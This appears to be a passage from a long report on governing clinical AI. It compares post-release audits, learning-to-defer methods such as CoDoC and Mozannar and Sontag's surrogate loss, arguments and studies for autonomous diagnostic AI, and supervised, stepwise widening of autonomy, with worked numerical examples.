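Another alternative is to monitor the results after release. Price suggests that experts audit random samples of a system's work, which would be much cheaper than having a doctor read everything. If 1% of a program's outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are harmful, the chance falls to about 18%, so finding rare errors requires much larger samples or a way to pick out suspicious cases. This monitoring may also lack clinicians' experience. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications with guidance on developing and evaluating decision-support software and found none that suggested involving health professionals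 in surveillance after release.

Someone must also be responsible for doing all this. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers define the intended use, document the limitations and validate updates. Hospitals and other providers would handle local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response, while clinicians would interpret the output for their patients. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 or later, would create some similar duties. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide, the rules require hospitals to assign qualified people to oversee each system, with the authority and technical means to switch it off. Abulibdeh and colleagues would go further, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems and shifting liability from clinicians to the institutions that design and deploy the systems.

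Much of this is expensive. Price warns that smaller and poorer hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally and tend to rely on their clinicians instead. A legal duty that a hospital can't afford to carry out could add paperwork and still leave the hospital relying on its doctors.

### The patient already in the room

Defenders of approval have a good reply to part of this argument, which is that monitoring finds harm only after it has occurred. An audit in March may show that a program keeps ordering diuretics for people on amlodipine, but that is too late to help a woman who became dizzy and fell in January.

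Suppose a group of clinics has 10,000 visits a month and the program makes this mistake in one visit out of 500. The mistake would affect 20 patients a month, or 60 before a quarterly audit finds the problem. If doctors caught half of the bad orders, approval would spare 30 of them. So approval can be worth having even if it is a weak safeguard, especially if the harm is permanent.

Yu argues that governance should prevent avoidable harm as well as assign responsibility for it afterwards. Yu proposes several protections, including a right to human involvement that can alter, suspend or reverse a decision, and says that merely having a clinician in the loop doesn't provide this.

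The reply is weaker against testing before release, which can find errors before any patient depends on the software. It also depends heavily on how many errors doctors catch. If they caught a tenth of the bad diuretic orders, approval would spare 6 patients instead of 30 and still take an hour of each doctor's day. At that rate, doctors might do better to spend the hour on the few orders that could do serious harm.

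## The case for dividing cases between AI and clinician

Clinicians who can't check every case well might protect patients better by checking fewer. Some researchers would let software decide the cases it handles best, without clinician review, and pass the rest to a clinician, a step they call deferral. Jia, Evans and Porter propose one version of this approach, in which AI acts alone on cases that meet set criteria.

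### Why dividing cases can beat either alone

The mistakes AI systems and doctors make only partly overlap, so each could compensate for some of the other's weaknesses. People who read scans often miss things because they are tired or distracted, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review. AI systems more often fail because a case differs from their training data or because they lack context.

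In a hypothetical example, a model and a group of clinicians judge the same 1,000 cases, and the model is confident about 800 of them.

| | Cases | Model right | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confident | 800 | 776 (97%) | 720 (90%) |
| Model unsure | 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 916 | 890 |

If the model decides the 800 cases and clinicians decide the 200, together they get 776 + 170 = 946 right. That is 30 more than the model alone and 56 more than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians read only a fifth as many cases. Although clinicians are less accurate than the model overall, they improve the result because they are more accurate on the 200 cases, where the model is weak.

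The gain over the model comes entirely from the 200 deferred cases. If clinicians' accuracy on those cases fell to 70%, they would get 140 right, the total would drop back to 916, and the hospital would be paying them to read the cases for no benefit. Their accuracy could fall this way because the 85% may have been measured when they saw these cases mixed with easier ones. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Much of the Same* that lay volunteers sorting pictures of galaxies did worse when the deferred set was lopsided.

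Even 946 is well short of what a perfect division of cases could achieve. If the model's and the clinicians' mistakes were independent within each row of the table, at least one side would be right on about 989 cases. Getting all 989 right would require knowing who was right about each patient, but in practice a method can only identify kinds of case on which one side usually does better.

Clinicians could instead combine the model's answer with their own judgement on every case, which in principle could beat any division. But *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) reports that, across 370 experimental results from many fields, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more common when the task was to make a decision and when the AI was better than the person.

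### Separate roles in radiology

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argued for dividing work between AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They think blending AI into everything radiologists do has largely failed, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* quotes Rajpurkar describing radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it".

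The editorial proposes three arrangements. In an AI-first sequence, software gathers the relevant history from the patient's record, and then a radiologist interprets the scan. In a doctor-first sequence, the radiologist writes detailed findings, and software condenses them into a conclusion with recommendations. Under case allocation, each scan goes to software, a radiologist, or both working together, depending on how complex and clear it is. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI, radiologists* describes case allocation.

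Only case allocation removes the radiologist from some cases. In the two sequences, the AI and the radiologist divide the work on each scan, so a radiologist still interprets every one.

Rajpurkar and Topol hope that separate roles will reduce both automation bias and automation neglect, which is ignoring software when it is right. A radiologist who never sees the software's output can't give it too much weight. But under case allocation, she would still know that a scan sent to her was probably hard for the software to read.

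In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, published by the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar said of the technology, "We're not there yet." He was waiting for systems that could handle the same range of tasks as a senior trainee, and suggested that independent bodies might certify them. He also has a commercial interest. In 2024 he co-founded a2z Radiology AI, which is building software to look for hundreds of findings in each scan, according to Radiology Today.

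Whether case allocation would work depends on how well software can choose the cases.

### A confidence threshold

The simplest way to divide cases is to set a threshold on the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability of disease. A hospital could let it clear everyone below 10%, flag everyone above 90% and defer everyone in between to a clinician. This works with any model that produces a probability, without retraining. But the model must be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which researchers have to test for each model.

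A threshold also ignores how good the clinician is. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. With a threshold, the model would defer those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Clinicians could have a weakness like this within the 200 unsure cases in the table. They might get 141 of 150 right (94%) but only 29 of the other 50 (58%), for the same total of 170. If the model is right on 70% of each group, it would get 35 of those 50. A threshold defers all 200 cases to the clinicians, giving 946 correct overall. A rule that accounted for the clinicians' weakness would leave the 50 cases to the model, raising the total to 952 and reducing the clinicians' work.

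The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may be 90% sure about a condition that doctors almost never get wrong, and a 90% threshold would leave the case to the model.

### The rule for deferring

A better rule compares the two deciders. The model should defer when

model's expected loss > clinician's expected loss + cost of the clinician's time

Loss is a number for how bad a mistake is, and expected loss is its average over patients like this one.

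Suppose a program estimates that a woman has a 10% chance of cancer, and the hospital considers one missed cancer as bad as 20 false alarms. Clearing her has an expected loss of 10% × 20 = 2 false alarms. Flagging her has an expected loss of 90% × 1 = 0.9, so if the program must decide, it should flag her.

Now suppose a clinician catches 90% of cancers in patients like this woman and correctly clears 80% of the healthy ones. The clinician's expected loss is 0.2 from missed cancers plus 0.18 from false alarms, or 0.38 in all. If the clinician's time on the case counts as 0.1 of a false alarm, the expected loss from deferring is 0.48. That is less than the 0.9 from flagging the woman, so the program should defer. If the time counts as 0.6, perhaps because other patients are waiting, the expected loss from deferring is 0.98 and the program should flag the woman itself.

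*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) expresses the right-hand side of the rule with two adjustable numbers, a weight on the clinician's mistakes and a fixed penalty for consulting her. Choosing these numbers is partly a value judgement.

When all mistakes count equally, the rule only has to compare the model's chance of being right with the clinician's. In the table, clinicians are right 15 percentage points more often than the model on the cases where the model is unsure. Deferring those cases to clinicians is worthwhile if a clinician's time on each case is worth less than avoiding 0.15 of a mistake.

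Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach, in which a model incurs a constant penalty for each case it passes on, is equivalent to this rule if the human decision-maker has the same expected loss on every case. Doctors' expected loss varies between cases, so a model needs to learn which cases they handle well and which they handle badly. Madras and colleagues called this learning to defer.

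### Training a model to defer

They tested it on the health records of about 67,000 patients, predicting which of them had other illnesses that raised their risk of dying in the next few years. No doctors took part, so a second program stood in for the doctor, with extra information about each patient's main diagnosis. The second program was wrong 16% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary model.

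In one version, the researchers made this simulated doctor less reliable for men by reversing 30% of its decisions about them. If it had been equally accurate for both sexes beforehand, its error rate for men would have risen to about 36%. The model that learned to defer sent the doctor more of the women's cases and fewer of the men's than a model that relied only on its own confidence. In a similar test on criminal defendants, the best combination of model and simulated decision-maker did better than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

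Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a neater way to train such a system, which treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. A model that sorts X-rays into "ill" and "healthy" gets a third output, and the three probabilities add up to 1. If "defer" has the highest probability, the case goes to the clinician.

Training a model usually means adjusting it in small steps that reduce its loss. Simply counting the combined system's mistakes doesn't work well for this, because a small adjustment usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smoother substitute, known as a surrogate loss. For each training case it is

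loss = −log p(true answer) − c × log p(defer)

where p is the probability the model gives to an output, and c is 1 if the clinician was right about the case and 0 if she was wrong.

The first term is the usual penalty for training a classifier. It is small when the model gives the true answer a high probability and grows as that probability approaches zero. The second term applies the same penalty to "defer", but only when the clinician was right. When she was wrong, the model can lower its loss only by raising the probability of the true answer.

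If a patient is ill and the model gives 60% to "ill", 10% to "healthy" and 30% to "defer", the first term is 0.51, using natural logarithms. The second term adds 1.20 if the clinician was right, which pushes the model to raise "defer" on similar cases, and nothing if she was wrong.

These pushes balance out over many cases. Suppose that 70% of a group of similar patients are ill and clinicians are right about 85% of the group. The loss is lowest when the model gives 38% to "ill", 16% to "healthy" and 46% to "defer", so it defers, the option with the highest probability. If clinicians were right about only 60%, the loss would be lowest with 44% for "ill" and 38% for "defer", and the model would decide. The deferral rule makes the same choices when it includes no penalty for using the clinician's time.

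Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss always leads to the rule's choices, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The guarantee is weaker for simpler models. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), losses of this type lack realizable consistency, so training can fail to find a perfect division of cases even when the model can represent one.

They also added a weight that can shrink the first term on cases the clinician got right. At zero, the model learns to classify only the cases the clinician got wrong. This helped a lot in simulations with very simple models, where the combined system was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than one that trained a classifier and a predictor of the human's accuracy separately and then compared their confidence.

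Their medical test used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist. In one version, she was always right about X-rays that showed support devices, such as tubes, and right 70% of the time about the others. The researchers chose this pattern because a patient with such a device may have a medical history the radiologist knows about. They measured how well the combined system ranked ill patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At its best, their method beat the separately trained one by 0.019 to 0.042, depending on the finding. When the simulated radiologist was right 70% of the time on every X-ray, the advantage shrank to between 0.003 and 0.010.

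The argument for learning to defer predicts this, since there is little to learn about a clinician who is equally good at everything. But a simulated radiologist whose accuracy depends on one visible feature is much easier to learn about than a real one.

### CoDoC and mammograms

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, so it needs a method that leaves the model unchanged and learns only when to defer. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) calls this a two-stage method.

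CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) takes this approach. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, many of them at Google or DeepMind, presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). It is an add-on that leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, as Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer to Human Experts* explains.

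To set up CoDoC, a hospital collects past cases and records the model's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC then compares how accurate the model and the clinicians were at different scores. Among scans with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the model might have been right 75% of the time and the clinicians 88%. When a new scan's score falls in a range where the clinicians did better, they decide. Otherwise, the model's answer is used.

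The researchers tested this on records from a UK breast screening programme that used double reading, in which two people read every mammogram and someone else arbitrates if they disagree. Compared with double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, missed the same share of cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. If double reading recalled 40 healthy women in every 1,000, CoDoC would recall 30.

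These numbers are impressive, but the study was retrospective, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The study used decisions that real readers had made during ordinary screening, so the result holds only if they would be just as accurate when they saw only the deferred third of the mammograms. Testing that assumption requires a study of working clinicians, and a trial like the Swedish one in mammography screening would be needed to show a benefit to patients.

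CoDoC makes finer distinctions than a plain threshold because it accounts for how well clinicians do at each score. But it still treats all scans with the same score alike. If clinicians were poor at identifying one type of tumour, CoDoC could adjust for this only if that tumour tended to produce particular scores.

### Sending reasons with the case

In all these systems, clinicians get the hardest cases without any help. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) proposes guided deferral, in which an LLM sends the clinician its reasoning along with the case.

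The system uses an LLM to read written reports of lower-back MRI scans and judge whether the patient has a narrowing around the spinal nerves. For each judgement, the LLM gives a probability, the main reason to think the narrowing is present and the main reason to think it isn't. A small classifier also estimates the probability from the LLM's internal values. The system defers the judgements whose probability is closest to 50%, using a confidence threshold without learning anything about the clinician.

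The main dataset had only 100 reports. Each covered three types of narrowing at six levels of the spine, which made 1,800 judgements, about 95% of them negative. The LLM was a 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open model from 2023. The researchers trained it further on answers from a larger version. It needed about 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patients' reports to an outside company.

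In a pilot study, 20 people judged the 30 cases, out of 540, that the system was least sure of. Each person answered first, and those who disagreed with the LLM then saw its reasoning and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with this guidance, and on average they did better than the LLM alone. Whether they changed their minds depended on whether the LLM was right, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

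This is encouraging, but the participants were biomedical researchers who didn't specialise in spinal disorders. A spine radiologist would probably gain less. The study also had no comparison group that was told the LLM disagreed but saw no reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons added. Knowing about the disagreement might have been enough to make people look again. And because people who agreed with the LLM moved straight on, the guidance couldn't correct mistakes that they and the LLM shared.

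### Choosing when to give advice

AI advice can also make a clinician's decisions worse, so *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a September preprint, presents a system that chooses whether to give it. The system can decide a case itself, defer to a clinician without advice, or defer and show the clinician the AI's opinion.

Their main test used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The researchers combined the radiologists' answers to represent a single average reader. They then trained a small program to choose among the three options for each of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a fracture. They repeated the test on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, which had radiologists' readings but none made with AI help. For these, they simulated both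 the AI's answers and the assisted radiologist's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best version of each deferral method.

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Learning to defer | Learning to defer with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

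On Collab-CXR, the new method made about a third as many errors as the radiologist with AI, and it deferred 38.2% of cases. Ordinary learning to defer did no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect it had too few images to learn anything useful about when to choose the radiologist.

The 97.5% may overstate the improvement because it is the best result from 40 combinations of program and input, though nearly all of them beat every reader working alone. Programs trained with a formal surrogate loss did worse than those trained with a simpler loss, so the formal loss's mathematical guarantees were of little benefit on a dataset this small.

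One version that received only the name of the finding, without the X-ray or the AI's answer, also scored 97.5%. It can only have learned a fixed list of who should handle each finding. Such a list might be very useful, and a hospital could easily check it, but the score isn't evidence that software can pick out the individual patients who need a doctor.

It may also save less work than the 38.2% suggests, since that figure appears to count individual findings rather than whole X-rays. If the list gave fractures to the radiologist and heart size to the AI, she would still have to open every image.

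### Making it work in a hospital

A deferral rule is limited by the data used to build it. To learn which cases the model handles better and which the clinician does, a hospital needs cases for which it knows the model's answer, the clinician's own answer and the correct answer. Confirming whether a woman who had a mammogram has cancer may take a biopsy or years of follow-up, and doctors rarely biopsy a woman whom every reader has cleared. Sun and colleagues found only one suitable public dataset, Collab-CXR, with real readings both with and without AI. It contains 324 X-rays.

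To make better use of scarce data, Mozannar and Sontag trained a program to predict where people would make mistakes, then used its predictions to fill in missing human answers. With human labels for 5,000 everyday pictures and none for another 50,000, this raised the combined accuracy to 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares confidence. Doctors' mistakes may be harder to predict than mistakes about everyday pictures.

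The shortage can get worse once the system is running. If the model decides 800 of every 1,000 cases alone, the hospital stops learning how well clinicians would have handled them. It could fix this by sending clinicians a random sample of those cases, but that would take up some of the time the system had saved.

Clinicians also differ from one another. The ten radiologists in Collab-CXR read different combinations of images, so training a separate rule for each would have left very little data per person. Pooling their data avoids that problem but can assign cases to a doctor when the model would do better, or the reverse. Suppose one doctor is right about 95% of the time on one kind of case, another about 65%, and the model about 75%. A rule based on the doctors' average of 80% defers to both, and the second doctor's patients would have done better with the model.

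Madras and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that a rule trained on some decision-makers can work for others because they share enough tendencies. But staff also change, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes a fixed set of experts.

Dividing cases between people and software can produce less fair results than either would alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets and measured how much more often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the software alone and 0.03 for a simulated person designed to be fair. When the system sent each tweet to whichever was more confident, the gap grew to 0.449. A hospital would therefore need to check the combined results for each group of patients, even if it had already checked the software and the doctors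 separately.

Finally, the model should defer only as many cases as clinicians have time to read. If a new scanner produced blurrier images, the model might be uncertain about 300 cases in every 1,000 instead of 200. A department with time for 200 would have to let the other 100 wait or leave them to the model. If the accuracy rates stayed the same, the model would make about 15 more mistakes on those 100 cases than clinicians would.

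Mozannar and Sontag show how to set clinicians' workload in advance. Their method ranks cases by how far the model's score for deferring exceeds its score for the best diagnosis, and sends clinicians the top 20%, or whatever share they can manage. This keeps the workload steady, but on a day with unusually many hard cases, the model would decide some that it should have deferred.

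## The case for autonomous AI where it outperforms doctors

A system that defers keeps a clinician for the cases she handles better than the model. Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, think that for much of the thinking work in medicine, patients may soon do better without her. They made the argument in *JAMA* in August 2026, in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*

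### The *JAMA* essay

Emanuel and colleagues say AI already matches or beats licensed doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose some of their skill.

More contentiously, they claim that a doctor who corrects a system more accurate than she is will probably make its results worse. Suppose software is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. A doctor who reviews every answer has 50 chances to fix a mistake and 950 to introduce one. If she fixes 20 mistakes and overturns 30 correct answers, 940 answers are right. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay supports the claim with a 2024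 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine.

But clinicians who are less accurate than the model overall can still improve results if they take only the cases it handles poorly, as in the earlier deferral example. The argument for autonomous AI is therefore stronger against having a doctor review every case than against having one take over selected cases.

The essay, as quoted by Axios, forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Medical Economics suggests that medicine could develop as chess did, where computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. However, every chess game ends with a known result, while a doctor or program that sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never get feedback about the error.

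Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI venture. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, whose models were used in several of the studies that support the authors' case.

Medical Economics describes some of the evidence cited for autonomous AI. In a test on 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator was right about four times as often as doctors, at 19.1% lower cost. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and few would choose to work that way on a difficult case.

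In a 2023 randomised trial that was closer to ordinary care, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it. Patients benefit either way, but some of that advantage may come from the AI being available between appointments rather than from better judgement.

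Three studies published earlier in 2026 test the broader claim about diagnosis and treatment.

### MIRA

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an agent developed mainly in Dresden and Heidelberg. They ran it inside a closed, simulated health record on 574 real emergency cases that a Boston hospital had treated between 2008 and 2019. A second AI agent played the patient and answered only from the documented history. MIRA could question the patient, request examination findings, order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule surgery and arrange admission. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to conduct the conversation and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to plan the next steps.

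On 311 of these cases, MIRA made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians were right 78.1% of the time, and a group of six doctors, most of them still in training, were right 71.1% of the time. The doctors chatted with the same simulated patient and could order the same tests, through a screen designed to resemble a commercial record system.

The ordering screen may have held the physicians back. Hospitals commonly let doctors order blood tests in ready-made panels, but here they had to choose from 246 separate tests, which takes effort for a person but not for software. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests that the Boston hospital had run, while the board-certified physicians requested 28.3%. The biggest gap in diagnosis was for pancreatitis (95.2% against 78.6%), which doctors usually confirm with a blood test, so part of MIRA's lead could come from more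 thorough ordering rather than better reasoning.

The cases also left out some of what makes emergency medicine hard. Every patient had one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. Ferber and colleagues excluded anyone the hospital had first admitted with a completely different diagnosis, though such patients may be the most likely to mislead a doctor or a program. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated patient's answers may be more orderly than real speech, and that the records may have been in the models' training data.

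In a separate test of 80 constructed cases, a modified version of MIRA had to decide who needed to stay in hospital. It admitted all 38 who did, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system that wrongly sent home 5% of patients who needed to stay would still have about a one in seven chance of admitting all 38.

Ferber and colleagues don't draw Emanuel's conclusion from their results. They write that medical agents should not currently replace professionals, and they expect early use to be in narrow tasks under a physician's explicit review.

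### AMIE's management study

Treating a patient over several weeks requires more than the right diagnosis. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, on this longer-term care. One part of AMIE chats with the patient. Another searches 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, drafts four treatment plans and merges them, within about a minute.

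Clinical providers in Canada and India prepared 100 scenarios, each covering three visits. An actor played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India, who could consult the same guidelines. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had written them. They rated AMIE's first-visit plan appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

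The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), reported 88% and 74% for the same measure and no significant difference at the two later visits. AMIE's treatment plans were more precise at every visit. At the third, specialists judged 91% of them precise enough, compared with 70% of the physicians' plans.

The test suited AMIE, which can read hundreds of pages in a minute, because each scenario was based on a pair of guidelines and the specialists graded how closely the plans followed guidelines. According to The Decoder, Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, said that many of AMIE's advantages lay in precision and completeness rather than in "clear differences in clinical correctness".

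The simulation also left out physical examination and the effects of treatment. Each patient's illness followed a course set in advance, so a bad plan at the first visit couldn't make the patient sicker by the second.

One result supports Emanuel's prediction of rapid progress. When the researchers moved AMIE's set-up to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, the set-up lost almost all its advantage over the plain model, because the plain model had improved so much. All the models in these studies are now old, and current ones would probably score higher on the same tests. But those tests still wouldn't require them to examine a patient or deal with the results of their plans.

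### Real emergency records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, came closer to clinical practice by using real patients' unedited records. The team, based mainly at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced internal medicine doctors the same text, taken from the records available at three points in each patient's visit. The model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses, and two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which came from the model.

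At triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs to be seen, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of 76 patients (67.1%). The two doctors did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%), according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* gives results for all three points, using a slightly larger set of 79 patients.

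| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The o1 model's lead over the better doctor fell from 11 percentage points to 4 as more information became available. This suggests that o1 is most useful early, when little is known about the patient.

But o1 depended on clinicians for its information. The triage record included a nurse's notes and presumptive diagnosis, and the later records included the treating doctors' reasoning. The study is good evidence that AI can get more out of such notes than two doctors who have never met the patient. It doesn't show how well AI would do if nobody had examined the patient and written the notes.

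The sample also included only patients ill enough to be admitted to hospital, so the study can't show whether o1 would recognise people who could safely go home. A correct diagnosis is only part of good care. Brodeur told eWeek that a model might get the diagnosis right "but also suggest unnecessary testing that could expose a patient to harm". His colleague Raj Manrai said none of the researchers believe the findings support replacing doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*.

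### The retinal test that needs no doctor

Since April 2018, the FDA has allowed the software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to make a diagnostic decision on its own. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Someone at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a doctor reading the pictures.

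In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which used more detailed images of the same patients' eyes. Their preset targets were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and got usable images from 96.1% of patients. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

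Unlike the three LLM studies, this trial tested the software on real patients in the kind of clinic where it would be used, and the question was narrow enough to have a clear answer. The targets were also for accuracy rather than for beating a doctor. Software can therefore qualify to act alone on a limited task by being accurate enough, which is a lower bar than the one Emanuel and colleagues think AI will clear.

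The software is also limited to identifying people who should see an eye specialist, who makes the final diagnosis. The maker accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The maker says that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

The FDA cleared a second company's system, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three further trials of a system called AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for its maker. The maker of LumineticsCore also funded *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study of a version with a cheaper handheld camera. After eight years, the newer systems still do much the same job as the first one.

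### When the alternative is no doctor

For many patients, the realistic alternative to AI is a long wait or no care. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that vision loss from diabetes is more common in places with few specialists. Software that misses more disease than specialists do could still help people who would otherwise never see one.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 240 have retinopathy, about the same share as in the 2018 trial. If the clinic refers everyone to an eye specialist and half of them go, a perfect specialist would find 120 cases. If the clinic tests everyone on the spot with software as accurate as IDx-DR, it would find about 209. It would also flag about 71 healthy people, but the specialist would see at most 280 patients instead of 500.

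Patients will take an autonomous AI test when it is easy to get. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in the randomised ACCESS trial, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

However, the 209 still need to see a specialist to be treated. If only half of them went, that would be about 105 people, fewer than the 120 under the old arrangement. The software improves on that number only if at least 58% go. That seems likely, since people who have been told they have an eye disease have more reason to make the trip, but the clinic would have to check.

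The access argument doesn't depend on AI being better than doctors. In a recent book, the physician Robert Wachter predicts that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", below care from doctors who use AI. Emanuel and colleagues reject this, but even if Wachter is right, care by AI alone is better than no care. The danger is that a health system could treat the software as a reason not to hire doctors, and the software would then be partly the cause of the shortage.

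### Simulated reasoning and real care

The main objection to the essay is that doing well in a simulation isn't the same as caring for patients. Catherine Pope, a medical sociologist at Oxford, said the MIRA and AMIE studies were at "some remove from the messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare", in a comment quoted by The Decoder. Ranji's warning about measuring processes instead of outcomes also applies, because none of the three LLM studies measured whether patients got better.

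According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, and that LLMs can still behave unpredictably. They reply that liability, regulation and payment rules limit how far anyone can test AI working without doctors in real clinics. Emanuel also told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays the discussion of how to use it and pay for it.

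Insurers have no category for paying for care delivered without a clinician, as epocrates points out, but obstacles like this haven't made trials impossible. Abràmoff and colleagues tested their software on 900 patients before the FDA had authorised any autonomous diagnostic system, and the insulin trial randomised real patients.

The breadth of the newer systems may be a bigger problem. The retinal trial covered one question about one disease, while MIRA chooses among more than 85,000 options, and no single trial could test them all. Researchers could test an LLM on one task at a time, perhaps starting with managing high cholesterol. If patients treated by the AI alone did at least as well as those with a doctor, that would justify letting it manage cholesterol, but not letting it decide which patients with chest pain can go home.

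## The case for widening autonomy in supervised steps

Testing AI on one task at a time could also show how much supervision each task needs. A hospital or regulator might begin with a doctor approving everything a system does, count the system's mistakes, and relax supervision only if there are few enough. The AMA's October 2026 framework takes roughly this approach. So does medical training, in which new doctors work under close supervision and gradually earn the right to decide alone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, lists a "digital residency" for software among the ideas officials want to evaluate.

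The main advantage of supervised use is that it produces evidence about real patients while someone can still stop a mistake. But the comparison with a young doctor is imperfect. A resident who has learned to judge chest pain has usually learned something about breathlessness too, whereas software that renews prescriptions well may be poor at choosing them. A company can also replace the model behind its product overnight, and the new model won't yet have the supervised record needed to justify the same autonomy.

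### Interview now, approval later

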